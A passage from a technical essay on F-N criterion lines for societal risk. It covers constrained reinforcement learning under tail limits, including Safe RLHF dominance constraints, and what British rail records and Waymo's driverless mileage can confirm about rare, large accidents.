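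Jongejan calls the method unscientific and hopes mainly to stimulate debate. The method ignores how many people live along each route, so a road through a city and a road through fields have the same limit if they carry the same goods. The national limit also comes from existing risk, which assumes that past accidents reveal what society accepts. Jongejan describes this assumption as controversial.

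One learned policy that controlled all six routes would need no such proxy. With the national line as its constraint, the solver would divide the allowance among the routes according to how much reward each would gain from a little more of it. When the routes have separate limits, the Lagrange multipliers measure these gains and so show how much reward the division loses at the margin. If the multiplier for accidents with 100 or more deaths is 200,000 on one route and 50,000 on another, moving an allowance of 10⁻⁶ a year from the second route to the first gains 0.2 units of reward and loses 0.05. The solver would keep moving allowance until the two multipliers were equal or the second route had none left.

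Whether to pool the limits depends on what the F-N line is for. Jongejan regards societal risk limits as a matter of efficiency and leaves fairness to the limits on individual risk, so he wants societal limits to differ from place to place. HSE, by contrast, says the upper region of its framework, where risk is unacceptable, essentially applies an equity-based criterion, which gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection. A regulator who agrees with Jongejan has reason to pool the limits, but one who thinks each community has a claim to the same protection from large accidents must keep them separate, even if this costs more.

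### How far the replies go

Defenders of criterion lines can say that a line is a screening limit, not a ranking. This distinction, which Bedford makes, answers the part of the objection about choosing the design with the lowest v, because a screening limit doesn't require that choice. It does not answer the inconsistency proof, which needs only the verdicts "tolerable" and "intolerable". The reply is stronger for human regulators than for solvers. HSE wants people to interpret its criteria with common sense, so an inspector who knows that both plants fail separately can discount a tolerable combined curve, whereas a solver has only the constraint.

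HSE also argues that utility-based criteria set no upper bound on risk, whereas society regards some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits. This is a good reason to have a limit, but it doesn't justify a separate limit at every accident size, because a regulator can cap expected disutility instead.

The most useful reply in practice is to fix the scope in advance. HSE's definition of a single major industrial activity covers one company's site or a whole pipeline, so an operator cannot choose the grouping after seeing the results. The two airlines could still make their exchange, because it changes what each company owns without changing the definition. The chosen boundary may also not be sensible. If a long pipeline and a short one have the same limit, the long one must be safer per kilometre. HSE's definition also fits a learned policy badly when a developer supplies the same controller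 to 1,000 separately owned plants. Each plant would have its own limit of 0.01/n and the developer would have none, although together the plants could have an accident with 1,000 or more deaths once a century.

The mathematical reply is that the policies within the limits form a convex set. If two policies meet every limit, so does any policy that divides its time between them, because each F(n) of the mixture lies between the two original values. A designer can therefore alternate between two compliant controllers at a plant without checking the combination, provided switching adds no risk.

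Evans and Verlander's complaint, though, concerns the policies outside the set. Those do not form a convex set, so a mixture of two of them can comply. If one policy has 0.15 accidents a year with 10 deaths each and another has 0.015 with 100 deaths each, both exceed the line 1/n, but a plant that chooses between them by a coin toss each day complies, with v = 0.825. Optimization can select such mixtures. In the plant with three modes, mode A exceeded the line 0.01/n by a factor of five and mode B by a factor of six, yet the best compliant policy used both, with safe production in between.

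The compliant and non-compliant policies both form convex sets only under a single limit on a weighted sum of accident frequencies, which separates them with one flat boundary. With two or more limits that all matter, the compliant policies lie in a corner, and a straight line between two non-compliant policies can pass through it. Full consistency in Evans and Verlander's sense therefore requires giving up all but one limit, which removes the protection at each accident size.

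How much the inconsistency matters depends on why someone wants those limits. The mixture above causes 1.5 expected deaths a year, the same as each of its parts, so a person who counts every death equally has no reason to accept the mixture and reject the parts. Someone unsure whether small or large accidents deserve more weight does have a reason, because the mixture halves the frequency of whichever kind is worse.

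A designer can reduce how much an operator gains from regrouping by setting one limit for each site and another for the whole fleet. With ten accident sizes and 1,000 sites, the fleet limit adds ten rows to the 10,000 already in the linear program. If each site has the limit 0.01/n and the fleet has 1/n, the solver can bring some sites up to their own line only by keeping others well below it. The fleet limit, unlike the site limits, depends on who owns the sites, because two operators with 1/n each are allowed twice as many accidents as one. A regulator can prevent this by giving each operator a share of a national limit in proportion to its output.

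## Simulator experiments with tail constraints

Researchers have trained policies under limits on rare, costly outcomes in small invented problems, on a model power network, with simulated robots and for language models. None of the experiments below used an F-N line. Most limited the total cost of an episode at one threshold, so they test chance constraints and CVaR limits, and only indirectly the exceedance constraints that a criterion line needs. Figures without a named source are calculated from the published numbers.

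### An invented problem with a known answer

Lu and Yi tested their method on a problem with eight states in a row. In each state the controller takes either a safe action, which earns 0.45, or a risky one, which earns between 0.72 and 0.87. The risky action's probability of leading to a bad state rises from 1.4% in the first state to 4% in the last, while the safe action's is always 0.2%. Reaching the bad state incurs a cost of 1, discounted by 5% for every step already taken, and ends the run.

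The limit allows a discounted cost above 0.50 in at most 13% of runs. A cost of 1 is discounted to below 0.50 after 14 steps, so the constraint effectively limits how often the controller reaches the bad state by step 13. The table compares policies for this problem. Its "always risky" and "always safe" rows are calculated from Lu and Yi's parameters and are not published results.

| Policy | Reward | Runs that exceed the cost threshold |
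|---|---|---|
| Always risky | 5.10 | 21% |
| Best policy found that may choose at random | 4.51 | 13% |
| Best policy that never chooses at random | 4.404 | Within the limit |
| Lu and Yi's method, 8 million samples per state and action | 4.400 | Within the limit |
| Expected-cost baseline, same samples | 3.91 | Within the limit |
| Always safe | 3.16 | 1.7% |

The chance-constrained controller earns about 14% less reward than it could by always taking the risk, and the expected-cost baseline earns 23% less. Lu and Yi set the baseline's budget at 0.13 × 0.50 = 0.065, because Markov's inequality then guarantees that its policy also meets the chance constraint. The experiment therefore measures the reward lost to that guarantee, and does not show that average budgets fail to enforce the tail limit.

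Requiring only that the average cost stay below the threshold of 0.50 would not have ruled out the controller that always takes the risk. That controller reaches the bad state in about 21% of runs and incurs a cost of at most 1 each time, so its average cost is well below 0.50, yet it exceeds the tail limit by a factor of 1.6. Lu and Yi did not run this comparison.

The problem is also easy for an average budget because its accidents are all nearly the same size. Every visit to the bad state by step 13 has a cost between 0.51 and 1. A well-chosen budget above 0.065 might therefore have done nearly as well as the chance constraint. Average budgets and chance constraints differ most when some accidents are hundreds of times worse than others, as on a criterion line.

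Lu and Yi's method returns a policy only when it can certify that the policy meets the limit. With 1,000 samples of each state and action, it returned none. With 2,000 it returned one in 30 of 150 trials, and with 5,000 or more it returned one in every trial. Every policy it returned met the true limit, which Lu and Yi could check exactly because they had set the problem's probabilities.

Another experiment used the version of the method that learns from simulated runs without estimating the probabilities. Training took 168 million runs. In 602,267 new runs, the selected policy exceeded the threshold 12.6% of the time and earned 4.30.

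### A battery on a power network

Lu and Yi's other test uses a simulator of the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard model of a power network. The controller charges or discharges a battery at one point in the network. Its inputs are the battery's charge level, which of four parts of the day it is, and which of four levels power demand is at. The reward is a rescaled operating benefit, and the cost measures how far the most heavily loaded line is above its rating. If that line is 15% over its rating in the first step, the cost is 0.30.

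The limit allows the discounted sum of these costs to exceed 0.30 in at most 15% of runs. If the four parts of the day are equal six-hour steps, discounting makes an overload two days ahead count about a quarter as much as one now.

The expected-cost baseline again had a budget small enough to guarantee the chance constraint, here 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045. Unlike Lu and Yi's method, the baseline could choose between policies at random at the start of each run.

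- With 1,500 samples of each state and action, Lu and Yi's method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000 it found the best policy in its class every time, with a reward of 4.464.
- The baseline returned no policy until it had 20,000 samples. Even with a million, its average reward was 4.455.

The difference in reward was only about 0.2%, so the baseline's main disadvantage was the amount of data it needed. All 599 policies from Lu and Yi's method satisfied the limit under the simulator's true probabilities.

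### Robots, hazards and ice

Tangri and Calliess tested their Cantelli method, which they call Canary, on harder tasks with neural-network policies. In EcoAnt, a simulated four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot steers towards a target and avoids hazardous areas. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid on which each visit to an icy tile adds 1 to the cost. In every task, at most 2% of episodes were allowed to exceed a limit on total cost, which was 150 for EcoAnt, 100 for PointGoal and 5.5 for IcyLake.

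The baselines were four existing algorithms. PPO has no safety constraint. CPO constrains the average of a cost that is 1 if the episode exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. CPPO and CVaR-CPO constrain the CVaR, and CVaR-CPO also learns the whole distribution of future cost. Tangri and Calliess trained each method 30 times from different random starting points. The table gives the average share of episodes over the limit, and the average reward, in the second half of training.

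| Method | EcoAnt: over limit | EcoAnt: reward | PointGoal: over limit | PointGoal: reward | IcyLake: over limit | IcyLake: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 69.4% | 1,321 | 51.2% | 69.0 | 30.8% | 1.00 |
| CPO | 3.0% | 203 | 6.0% | 12.1 | 4.1% | 0.96 |
| CPPO | 4.8% | 48 | 4.5% | 7.3 | 35.4% | 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 123 | 1.5% | 6.4 | 2.0% | 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2% | 81 | 1.1% | 4.0 | 1.6% | 0.67 |

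Canary was the only method whose average was below 2% on all three tasks. All 30 of its runs on EcoAnt were below 2%, but only 87% of its runs on each of the other two tasks were. CVaR-CPO was as reliable on PointGoal and had a higher reward. Canary's reward was lower than the unconstrained reward by about 94% on EcoAnt and PointGoal and 33% on IcyLake. The other constrained methods also lost most of the reward on EcoAnt and PointGoal, so most of the loss on those tasks comes from the limit itself.

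The CVaR methods that violated the chance constraint must also have failed to enforce their own limits, because a CVaR limit is stricter than the chance constraint with the same threshold and probability. CPPO, for example, exceeded the IcyLake limit in 35% of episodes, slightly more often than the algorithm with no constraint.

Tangri and Calliess attribute such failures to noisy estimates. When an algorithm estimates an event's probability p from N episodes, the variance of the estimate divided by p² is about 1/(pN). Estimating a probability of 2% to within a tenth of its value therefore takes about 5,000 episodes, and estimating one of 10⁻⁵ takes about 10 million. CVaR has the same problem. The exceedance constraints that encode a criterion line also use costs of 0 or 1, so an algorithm that counted simulated accidents would have the same difficulty as CPO, but much worse.

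Canary avoids this by using the mean and variance, since every episode with a nonzero cost contributes to both. That suits battery use, because the robot uses some power in every episode. But a plant on the line 0.01/n has a fatal accident in only about 1 year in 100, and the few years with hundreds of deaths dominate the variance. For that line, with a cap of 1,000 deaths, an algorithm would need about 3.4 million simulated years to estimate the average squared death toll to within 10%, but only 500,000 years to estimate the frequency of accidents with 50 or more deaths to the same accuracy. Tangri and Calliess say that Canary's stability depends on costs being common.

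Canary's safety record is also partly due to its loose inequality. In every EcoAnt and PointGoal run, the final policy violated the Cantelli condition that the algorithm was meant to satisfy, but most of these policies met the 2% limit because the condition is much stricter than the limit. Across a range of limits on IcyLake, the share of episodes over the threshold settled at a quarter to a half of the share allowed.

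In these runs, assuming that total cost follows a normal distribution, as researchers often do, greatly underestimated the violation rates. A normal distribution with the mean and variance of Canary's policies predicts violation probabilities of around 10⁻⁹ on EcoAnt and 10⁻⁷ on PointGoal. The true rates were about 2 million and 30,000 times higher. The EcoAnt prediction equals the frequency that the Dutch line permits for accidents with 1,000 or more deaths, but violations actually occurred in about 1 episode in 500.

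### Several limits at once

Tangri and Calliess set a limit at only one threshold in each task, as did Lu and Yi, whose theory allows several. A criterion line needs a limit at every chosen accident size. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023) presents an algorithm for robots that must meet several safety constraints at once, such as keeping their distance from obstacles, staying inside an area and not falling over. The algorithm learns the distribution of future costs, so it can limit risk measures as well as averages.

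According to the paper, the chance of adjusting the policy in the wrong direction grows exponentially with the number of constraints, because each estimate may be wrong. If each of ten independent estimates had a 5% chance of pointing the wrong way, there would be a 40% chance that at least one did. The estimates for a criterion line would be less independent, because an accident with 1,000 deaths counts towards every limit, so their errors would partly coincide. But the estimates would be noisiest for the limits at the largest accident sizes, which would depend on the fewest accidents.

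The robot's constraints also concern separate hazards. The costs for distance and falling can occur with similar frequency, whereas the limits on a criterion line differ by several powers of ten. An algorithm that handles the robot's constraints well may still neglect the smallest limits on a criterion line unless the designer divides each constraint by its limit.

### The harm distribution of a language model

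The published work closest to a criterion line concerns chatbots. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained on people's ratings of answers, supplies the reward. A variant called Safe RLHF trains separate models for helpfulness and harm and limits the average harm score. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on the average with a first-order stochastic dominance constraint, which requires the trained model to be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of harm. This has the same form as requiring an F-N curve to stay below a line at every n.

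The procedure samples answers from both models, scores them for harm and sorts each model's scores. It then compares the two lists rank by rank, from least to most harmful. The designer can give some ranks more weight. Putting most of the weight on the worst ranks makes the comparison similar to CVaR, and other weights correspond to other spectral risk measures.

Chittepu and colleagues report that their model gave less harmful answers than Safe RLHF on the BeaverTails data set, and that the advantage carried over to HarmBench, a test set unlike the training data. The model remained competitive with Safe RLHF in helpfulness. These results support the method as a way to train a less harmful chatbot, but it is less clear whether they support dominance itself, because of how the constraint works.

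The constraint averages how much less harmful the new model is than the reference at each rank, counting ranks where it is more harmful as zero, and requires that average to reach a minimum. Suppose 99 in 100 answers from the reference model have a harm score of 1 and the other has 10. A new model scores 0 on 99 answers and 200 on the last. The average improvement is 0.99, so the new model passes any minimum up to that value, even though its worst answers are 20 times as harmful as the reference's and average harm has risen from 1.09 to 2. The new model would fail an expected-cost limit set at the reference's average.

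Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not by itself establish dominance. Putting all the weight on the worst 1% of answers would catch this case. The designer could also sum the gaps at the ranks where the new model is worse and require the total to be zero, which would establish true dominance, at least within the sample.

*High-confidence* Safe RLHF, another published variant, requires a high probability that the limit on average harm holds. This guards against an unlucky sample, but it does not separately limit rare and very harmful answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists this variant beside the dominance method.

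The dominance method uses an earlier version of the same chatbot from training as its reference, whereas a criterion line comes from outside the system. Even true dominance would therefore mean only that the new version is no worse than the old one. The harm scores come from a model trained on people's preferences between answers and have no unit. A score of 10 doesn't mean ten times as many injuries as a score of 1, so nobody could compare the distribution with a regulator's line without first converting scores into deaths.

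Cen and colleagues also avoid choosing a benchmark. Their algorithm uses its current policy as the benchmark, looks for one that dominates it, and repeats. They object that a fixed benchmark cannot separate two compliant policies with the same average reward, even if one dominates the other. In their tests, which included reinforcement learning, the algorithm performed comparably to ordinary methods and achieved better trade-offs against risk. It would suit a designer who wants to keep reducing risk after a policy complies, but it does not guarantee that the final policy is tolerable.

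### Driving with a cost for risk to others

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a driving policy in a simulator that replayed 1,300 recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset. Their constraint is an ordinary expected-cost budget, but the cost itself is unusual.

For each pair of road users, the risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm. Harm is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the speed of the impact, adjusted for the masses involved, so a cyclist suffers more than the lorry that hits him. The cost then combines three quantities:

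- the average risk over all road users
- the differences between their risks, which penalises shifting danger onto one person
- the worst harm that any collision could cause, whatever its probability

Li and Okhrin found that the cost was close to zero at most steps, with occasional spikes, and that their algorithm learned little from so few high-cost examples. They therefore stored past experience and replayed the surprising moments more often, correcting for the oversampling.

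With a budget of 1.0, only the full method met its average budget during training. The versions without prioritised replay or without a memory network exceeded it, although all earned similar rewards. These baselines are therefore not examples of policies that meet an average limit but violate a tail limit.

In tests on 75 new scenes, a policy trained without any cost exposed others to an average risk of 0.398. The full method reduced this to 0.099 with a budget of 1.0 and 0.071 with a budget of 0.6. Adding the cost to the reward as a fixed penalty gave 0.158. The reported spread for the best result, ±0.074, is as large as the result itself.

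Li and Okhrin also counted the worst moments, when a collision was less than two seconds away and the risk to others was above 0.25. Their method had only three isolated cases, and the policy without a cost had the most. But they counted these moments afterwards and did not limit them during training.

The risk figures rank situations by danger, which is enough to train a more careful driver. A regulator could not compare them with a limit of 10⁻⁵ a year, because they are not accident frequencies. The method assigns a collision probability of zero unless the car's planned path overlaps another road user's expected path, so another car that unexpectedly swerves across the road adds nothing until the prediction changes. For pedestrians and cyclists, Li and Okhrin used the paths these people actually took, with some random noise added, and a car on the road would not have that information. Where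 paths overlap, the formula gives a probability of 1 if the car is heading for the exact centre of the predicted position, however uncertain that prediction is.

The cost also doesn't measure how many people one accident could kill. The average risk and the worst harm are the same whether twenty people each face a risk of 0.1 or only one person does. To use a criterion line, the designer would have to estimate the number of deaths in each possible collision and the probability of each number.

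### Probabilities of a few per cent

The experiments constrained much more common events than those on regulators' lines.

| Experiment | Tail probability allowed | Tail levels limited at once |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and Yi, invented problem | 13% of runs | 1 |
| Lu and Yi, battery | 15% of runs | 1 |
| Tangri and Calliess, three tasks | 2% of episodes | 1 in each task |
| Chittepu and colleagues, chatbot | None stated; compared with a reference model | All sampled ranks, added into one total |
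| Li and Okhrin, driving | None; average budget only | 0 |

The smallest probability in the table is 2%. If an episode represents a year, that is 100 times the frequency at HSE's criterion point, 2,000 times the Dutch limit for accidents with ten or more deaths and 20 million times the limit for 1,000 or more. If an episode represents a day, 2% means about seven violations a year, and each of these ratios is 365 times larger.

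More computing would close part of this gap. If each of Lu and Yi's 168 million training runs counts as one year, they would contain about 1,700 accidents at a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year, but probably none at 10⁻⁹, where the expected number is 0.17. Replaying rare events, as Li and Okhrin do, makes better use of the events that occur but cannot add events that have not occurred.

A designer who controls the simulator can make accidents more frequent. In the plant with three modes, the accident with 1,000 deaths happens 6 × 10⁻⁵ times a year in mode B. Estimating that frequency to within 10% by counting takes about 1.7 million simulated years. If the simulator makes the accident a thousand times more likely and counts each one as a thousandth of an accident, about 1,700 years are enough. This technique, importance sampling, needs the true probability as an input. It helps the algorithm learn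 how the policy affects a risk that the designer has already quantified.

### What a simulator can settle

The three-mode plant, though unrealistic, is enough for a first test of whether a learning algorithm can enforce a criterion line, because a linear program gives the plant's best compliant policy exactly. An experimenter could hide the accident frequencies from the algorithm, give it the two limits from the line 0.01/n, and measure how close it comes to that policy. The comparison should include a budget of 0.075 expected deaths a year, the total that the line allows. A budget set low enough to guarantee compliance, like the baselines in Lu and Yi's tests, could not reveal the failure that the line is supposed to prevent. Later versions could add accidents of many sizes, up to ten limits, and a neural network in place of a table.

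A simulator experiment with tail constraints could show how well an algorithm optimises under them, including whether it meets every limit, how much reward it loses, how many samples it needs and whether it neglects the smallest limits. Because the experimenter knows the true frequencies, the results would be exact for that simulator.

Simulated results don't establish how often real accidents happen, because the simulator's designer decides which accidents can happen. In the battery test, demand has four levels, and the highest is 1.42 times the base level. The state contains only the battery's charge, the time of day and the demand, so power lines never fail and the battery never catches fire. A policy can meet its limit over a million simulated years without encountering either event.

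Optimisation makes the omission more serious, because the best policy for the three-mode plant reaches the maximum frequency the line allows for accidents with 1,000 deaths. If the real accident is three times as frequent as the simulated one, the policy exceeds the line by a factor of three, and further training in the same simulator will not reveal this. An experimenter can change the assumed frequency and recompute the best policy. Tripling the frequency cuts the time spent in mode B from 17% to about 6%. Choosing between these figures requires evidence from outside the simulator.

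## Accident records and what testing can confirm

In the three-mode plant, the best compliant policy was limited by the modeled frequency of its largest accident. Accident records can be used to check such a frequency only if accidents of that size have happened often enough to count. Transport has some of the longest records. The calculations below without a named source are elementary and unpublished.

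### Britain's railways since 1967

Andrew Evans, who with Verlander raised the objection to criterion lines, drew F-N curves from fatal accidents on British transport. His report for HSE, *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*, covers 1967 to 2001. It compares fatal railway accidents with those on the roads and in the air, and shows separately the train accidents that automatic train protection could have prevented. This system brakes a train that passes a red signal or goes too fast. Curves of this kind can be drawn from a count of accidents and years, without a model.

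Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, continues the railway record to the end of 2019. He lists 81 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns, with 321 deaths. He separately counts 196 collisions between trains and road vehicles, most of them at level crossings, with 273 deaths. The table shows the two F-N curves obtained by dividing his counts by 53 years.

| Deaths n | Train accidents with n or more deaths | F(n) per year | Train and road vehicle collisions with n or more deaths | F(n) per year |
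|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1.53 | 196 | 3.70 |
| 2 | 44 | 0.83 | 38 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.34 | 5 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.094 | 2 | 0.038 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.057 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average slope between 1 and 10 deaths is −1.2 for train accidents, −2.0 for collisions with road vehicles, and −1.6 for the two combined. HSE cited past incidents to support its slope of −1, but the slope of an accident record depends on which accidents the analyst counts together.

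Three of the 81 train accidents, at Hither Green in 1967, Clapham Junction in 1988 and Ladbroke Grove in 1999, caused 115 of the 321 deaths. Ladbroke Grove happened after Evans had finished the analysis in *Fatal train accidents on Britain's mainline railways* (2000) but before its publication. In the abstract, Evans called it by far the most severe accident ever to have occurred in Great Britain with modern rolling stock. His later list has 15 fatal accidents to modern passenger trains before Ladbroke Grove, with an average of 2.5 deaths. Ladbroke Grove raised the average to 4.3.

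The 53-year average also overstates the present risk, because railways have become much safer. Evans estimates that fatal train accidents per train-kilometre fell by 7.4% a year, giving a mean of 0.17 accidents a year in 2019. He found no significant trend in the number of deaths per accident. If the mix of sizes has stayed the same, accidents with 30 or more deaths now happen about once in 155 years, though that figure depends heavily on the fitted trend. Britain had no fatal train accident of this kind from 2008 to 2019, but twelve years without one rule out only frequencies above about 0.25 a year.

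The largest accident on the list killed 49 people, one fewer than the 50 at HSE's criterion point. There is no evidence in the record that 49 is an upper limit. The Independent's *Spain train crash* lists a European accident in which a train hit a road bridge and 101 people died, and a 2023 collision at Tempi, Greece, that killed 57.

### How much exposure each point needs

Suppose a system has accidents of a given size independently of one another, at a constant rate of p a year. The probability of seeing none in T years is exp(−pT). Ruling out a rate of p with 95% confidence requires this probability to be at most 5%, which takes at least ln(20)/p, or about 3/p, years without an accident. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

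The next table applies it to two criterion lines. The last column assumes that one unchanged controller runs 1,000 similar plants and that the line applies to each plant.

| Line and size | Permitted frequency per year | System-years needed with no such accident | Calendar years for 1,000 plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01/n, 1 death | 0.01 | 300 | 0.3 |
| 0.01/n, 50 deaths | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 15,000 | 15 |
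| 0.01/n, 1,000 deaths | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 300 |
| Dutch line, 10 deaths | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 300 |
| Dutch line, 1,000 deaths | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 3 million |

These figures are minimums, because a single accident with 50 or more deaths raises the requirement at that point on the criterion line from 15,000 to about 23,700 system-years. A system that meets the limit can also fail the test by chance. If its true frequency is half the limit, it has a 78% chance of at least one such accident in 15,000 system-years. Even at a tenth of the limit, it fails about a quarter of the time.

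Retraining makes compliance harder to confirm, because if an operator updates the policy every few months, data from earlier years are evidence about the new version only to the extent that it behaves like the old ones. If a regulator applies the line to the whole fleet, 1,000 plants together supply one system-year per calendar year, so confirming compliance at the 50-death point would take 15,000 calendar years.

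### Substitutes for waiting

Analysts who cannot wait that long infer the frequency of large accidents from what they can observe or simulate. They often fit a curve to past accidents and extend it to larger ones. The curve may be a power law, which is a straight line on an F-N diagram. The generalised Pareto distribution, from extreme-value theory, is more flexible because it also allows tails that fall faster or stop at a maximum size.

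Evans's railway data show that a fitted tail can give very uncertain estimates for large accidents. A power law fitted by maximum likelihood to the 18 train accidents with five or more deaths has a slope of about −1.5, with a 95% range from −0.8 to −2.2. Extending the fit to 1,000 deaths gives a central estimate of one accident in about 9,000 years, and the ends of the range give one in about 220 years and one in about 380,000 years. Leaving out the three largest accidents steepens the slope to −2.6 and lowers the estimated frequency of a 1,000-death accident by a factor of more than 500.

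A fit also can't make up for missing data. A train holds a limited number of people, so the true curve must drop at some point, but 18 accidents don't show where. The extreme-value family can represent such a maximum, but it has to be estimated from the same 18 accidents. A fit can instead underestimate the frequency of large accidents when they have different causes from small ones. For example, thousands of minor leaks at a chemical plant reveal little about how often a storage tank will explode.

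Well-designed importance sampling, which makes rare accidents more common in a simulator, can shorten testing by several orders of magnitude, according to Arief, Glynn and Zhao (2018), in *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles*. The technique can also produce a wrong answer with a small stated error. Suppose a catastrophe can happen in two ways, and the designer knows only about the first:

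- The known route has a frequency of 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year. The designer makes it a thousand times more likely, and 10,000 simulated years produce about 100 cases.
- The unknown route has a frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and the simulator leaves it at that. The same 10,000 years have a 74% chance of containing no case at all.

The designer then usually reports 1 × 10⁻⁵ as accurate to about 10%, when the true total is four times as high. If the unknown route turns up once, the estimate rises to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is nearly three times too high.

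Arief and colleagues describe a similar problem in choosing where to test cars. Their method picks the routes and times of day expected to provide the most information at an acceptable risk. They tried it on a month of recorded American driving, divided into 16 groups of routes and 8 periods of the day, and counted an event as risky when another road user was within 10 feet and getting closer. The method stopped after 100 test drives, whereas random selection would have needed 564 to reach the target accuracy. They warn of "local confidence", in which results from selected conditions seem to hold everywhere, and they required at least 100 drives partly to guard against it. Without that minimum, the method would have stopped after 61. The experiment measured near misses, so it gives no estimate of deaths.

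Splitting breaks the path to a catastrophe into stages without changing the simulator's probabilities. Suppose a tank overheats in 1 year in 100, its relief valve then fails 1 time in 100, and the resulting rupture reaches a town 1 time in 10, so the catastrophe has a frequency of 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year. The analyst simulates until some tanks overheat, saves those states, starts many copies from each, and repeats this at the next stage. With about 21,000 runs in total, the analyst can estimate each stage's probability to within 10% and their product to within about 17%. Plain simulation would need about 3.3 million simulated years for the same accuracy. The analyst may never see a rupture that happens without overheating, such as one caused by a vehicle hitting the tank, because its path lies outside the stages.

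Fault and event trees are used to calculate accident frequencies from the failure rates of components. A fault tree works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and an event tree works forward from a first failure to its possible outcomes. If a leak happens once in 10 years and the shut-off valve and the alarm each fail independently 1 time in 100, both fail during a leak with a frequency of 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year. That is the limit at 1,000 deaths on the line 0.01/n. If one valve failure in ten results from a power cut that also silences the alarm, the frequency rises to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ a year, eleven times higher, even though each component is as reliable as before.

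Britain's rail industry has a model of this general kind, and Evans compares it with the accident record. The Rail Safety and Standards Board's Safety Risk Model covers the precursors and consequences of about 130 kinds of accident, and uses expert judgement as well as data. For collisions between trains and road vehicles, which still kill people in most years, its estimates of yearly deaths have been 0.8 to 1.3 times those from the record. For the much rarer train accidents, they have been 1.4 to 2.6 times as high. In the most recent comparison, for 2016, the model's estimate is 2.3 deaths a year and the estimate from the record is 0.9. The two classify accidents slightly differently, but not enough to explain the gap. The model may include the risk of disasters that have not happened yet, or it may be too pessimistic, and another decade without a major crash would not settle which.

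### A driverless fleet

Arief and colleagues wrote in 2018 that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, had logged over 3.5 million miles, with only a few safety-critical events to learn from. In September 2026 Waymo reported that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse. The second category includes deaths, but the announcement has no separate figure for them.

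Waymo's reported safety gains are based on small crash counts. Over about 221 million miles to March 2026, its safety page reports 94% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than expected from human drivers, or 47 fewer crashes. That implies about 50 expected crashes and 3 actual ones, so at most about three can have been fatal. Allowing for chance variation in a count of three, the reduction could be anywhere from 82% to 99%, which is still a large improvement. The benchmark is another source of uncertainty. Waymo compares its cars with human driving on surface streets, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance.

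The miles used in a comparison with human drivers can be checked against a criterion line, although the comparison itself is not one. At 15,000 miles a year, 270 million miles are 18,000 car-years. Even if no crash had been fatal, that would rule out only fatal-crash rates above 1 in 6,000 per car per year. Confirming the rate of 1 in 100,000 per car per year in TU Delft's car example would take 300,000 car-years, or 4.5 billion miles, without a death.

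For larger accidents, the result depends heavily on what counts as one system. If each car is a system, the record exceeds the 15,000 system-years needed at HSE's point, assuming that no crash killed 50 people. But Waymo drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, or about 200 million a year. A limit of 1 in 5,000 per car per year would allow a fleet of that size two or three accidents with 50 or more deaths every year. If the whole fleet is the system, the record amounts to about 1.4 years at the present scale, which rules out only frequencies above about two a year for a kind of accident that has never happened.

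The record therefore gives strong evidence about serious injuries, some about single deaths, and almost none about accidents with many deaths. It also becomes less relevant as the service changes. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing to drive without a human driver in four more cities and had begun testing another type of vehicle. In its September 2025 release notes, Waymo (2025) left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its comparison with human drivers because it had driven too few miles there.

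### Faults that every copy shares

When applying the rule of three, an observer can add up years from different cars only if their accidents are independent. Accidents among cars running copies of one program are not independent when the same situation can make all the copies fail.

If a fleet of 10,000 cars in one city has software that mishandles a once-in-20-years storm, a year of operation produces 10,000 car-years but covers only one year of the city's weather. That year has a 95% chance of containing no such storm, however large the fleet is. When the storm comes, every car meets it on the same day. If one car in 200 kills one person, 50 people die. Counted as one accident, this has a frequency of 0.05 a year, 250 times the frequency at HSE's criterion point, and it could not have been predicted from 10,000 car-years without an accident.

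Survey statisticians have a formula for the similar problem of interviewing many people from the same household or village. If the outcomes of any two cars have correlation ρ, then n cars are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cars for estimating an average rate. With ρ = 0.001, 10,000 cars are worth about 909, and doubling the fleet raises this only to 952. No fleet of any size is worth more than 1/ρ, or 1,000 cars.

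Software updates should be counted separately. If 100 updates pass without a serious shared fault, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 3% of updates contain one. At ten updates a year, a 3% rate would mean a serious fault about every three years. To confirm with the same confidence that such faults occur no more than once a century, the developer would need 3,000 consecutive updates without one, which would take 300 years.

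Developers can send an update to 1% of the fleet first. This limits how many people a fault can harm and catches faults that appear quickly. It does not catch a fault that appears only in a storm, unless a storm comes during the trial.

### Where a learner finds the errors

The highest points on a criterion line therefore depend on a model, and a solver tends to select the activities whose risk the model underestimates most. An example with many similar activities shows how large this effect can be.

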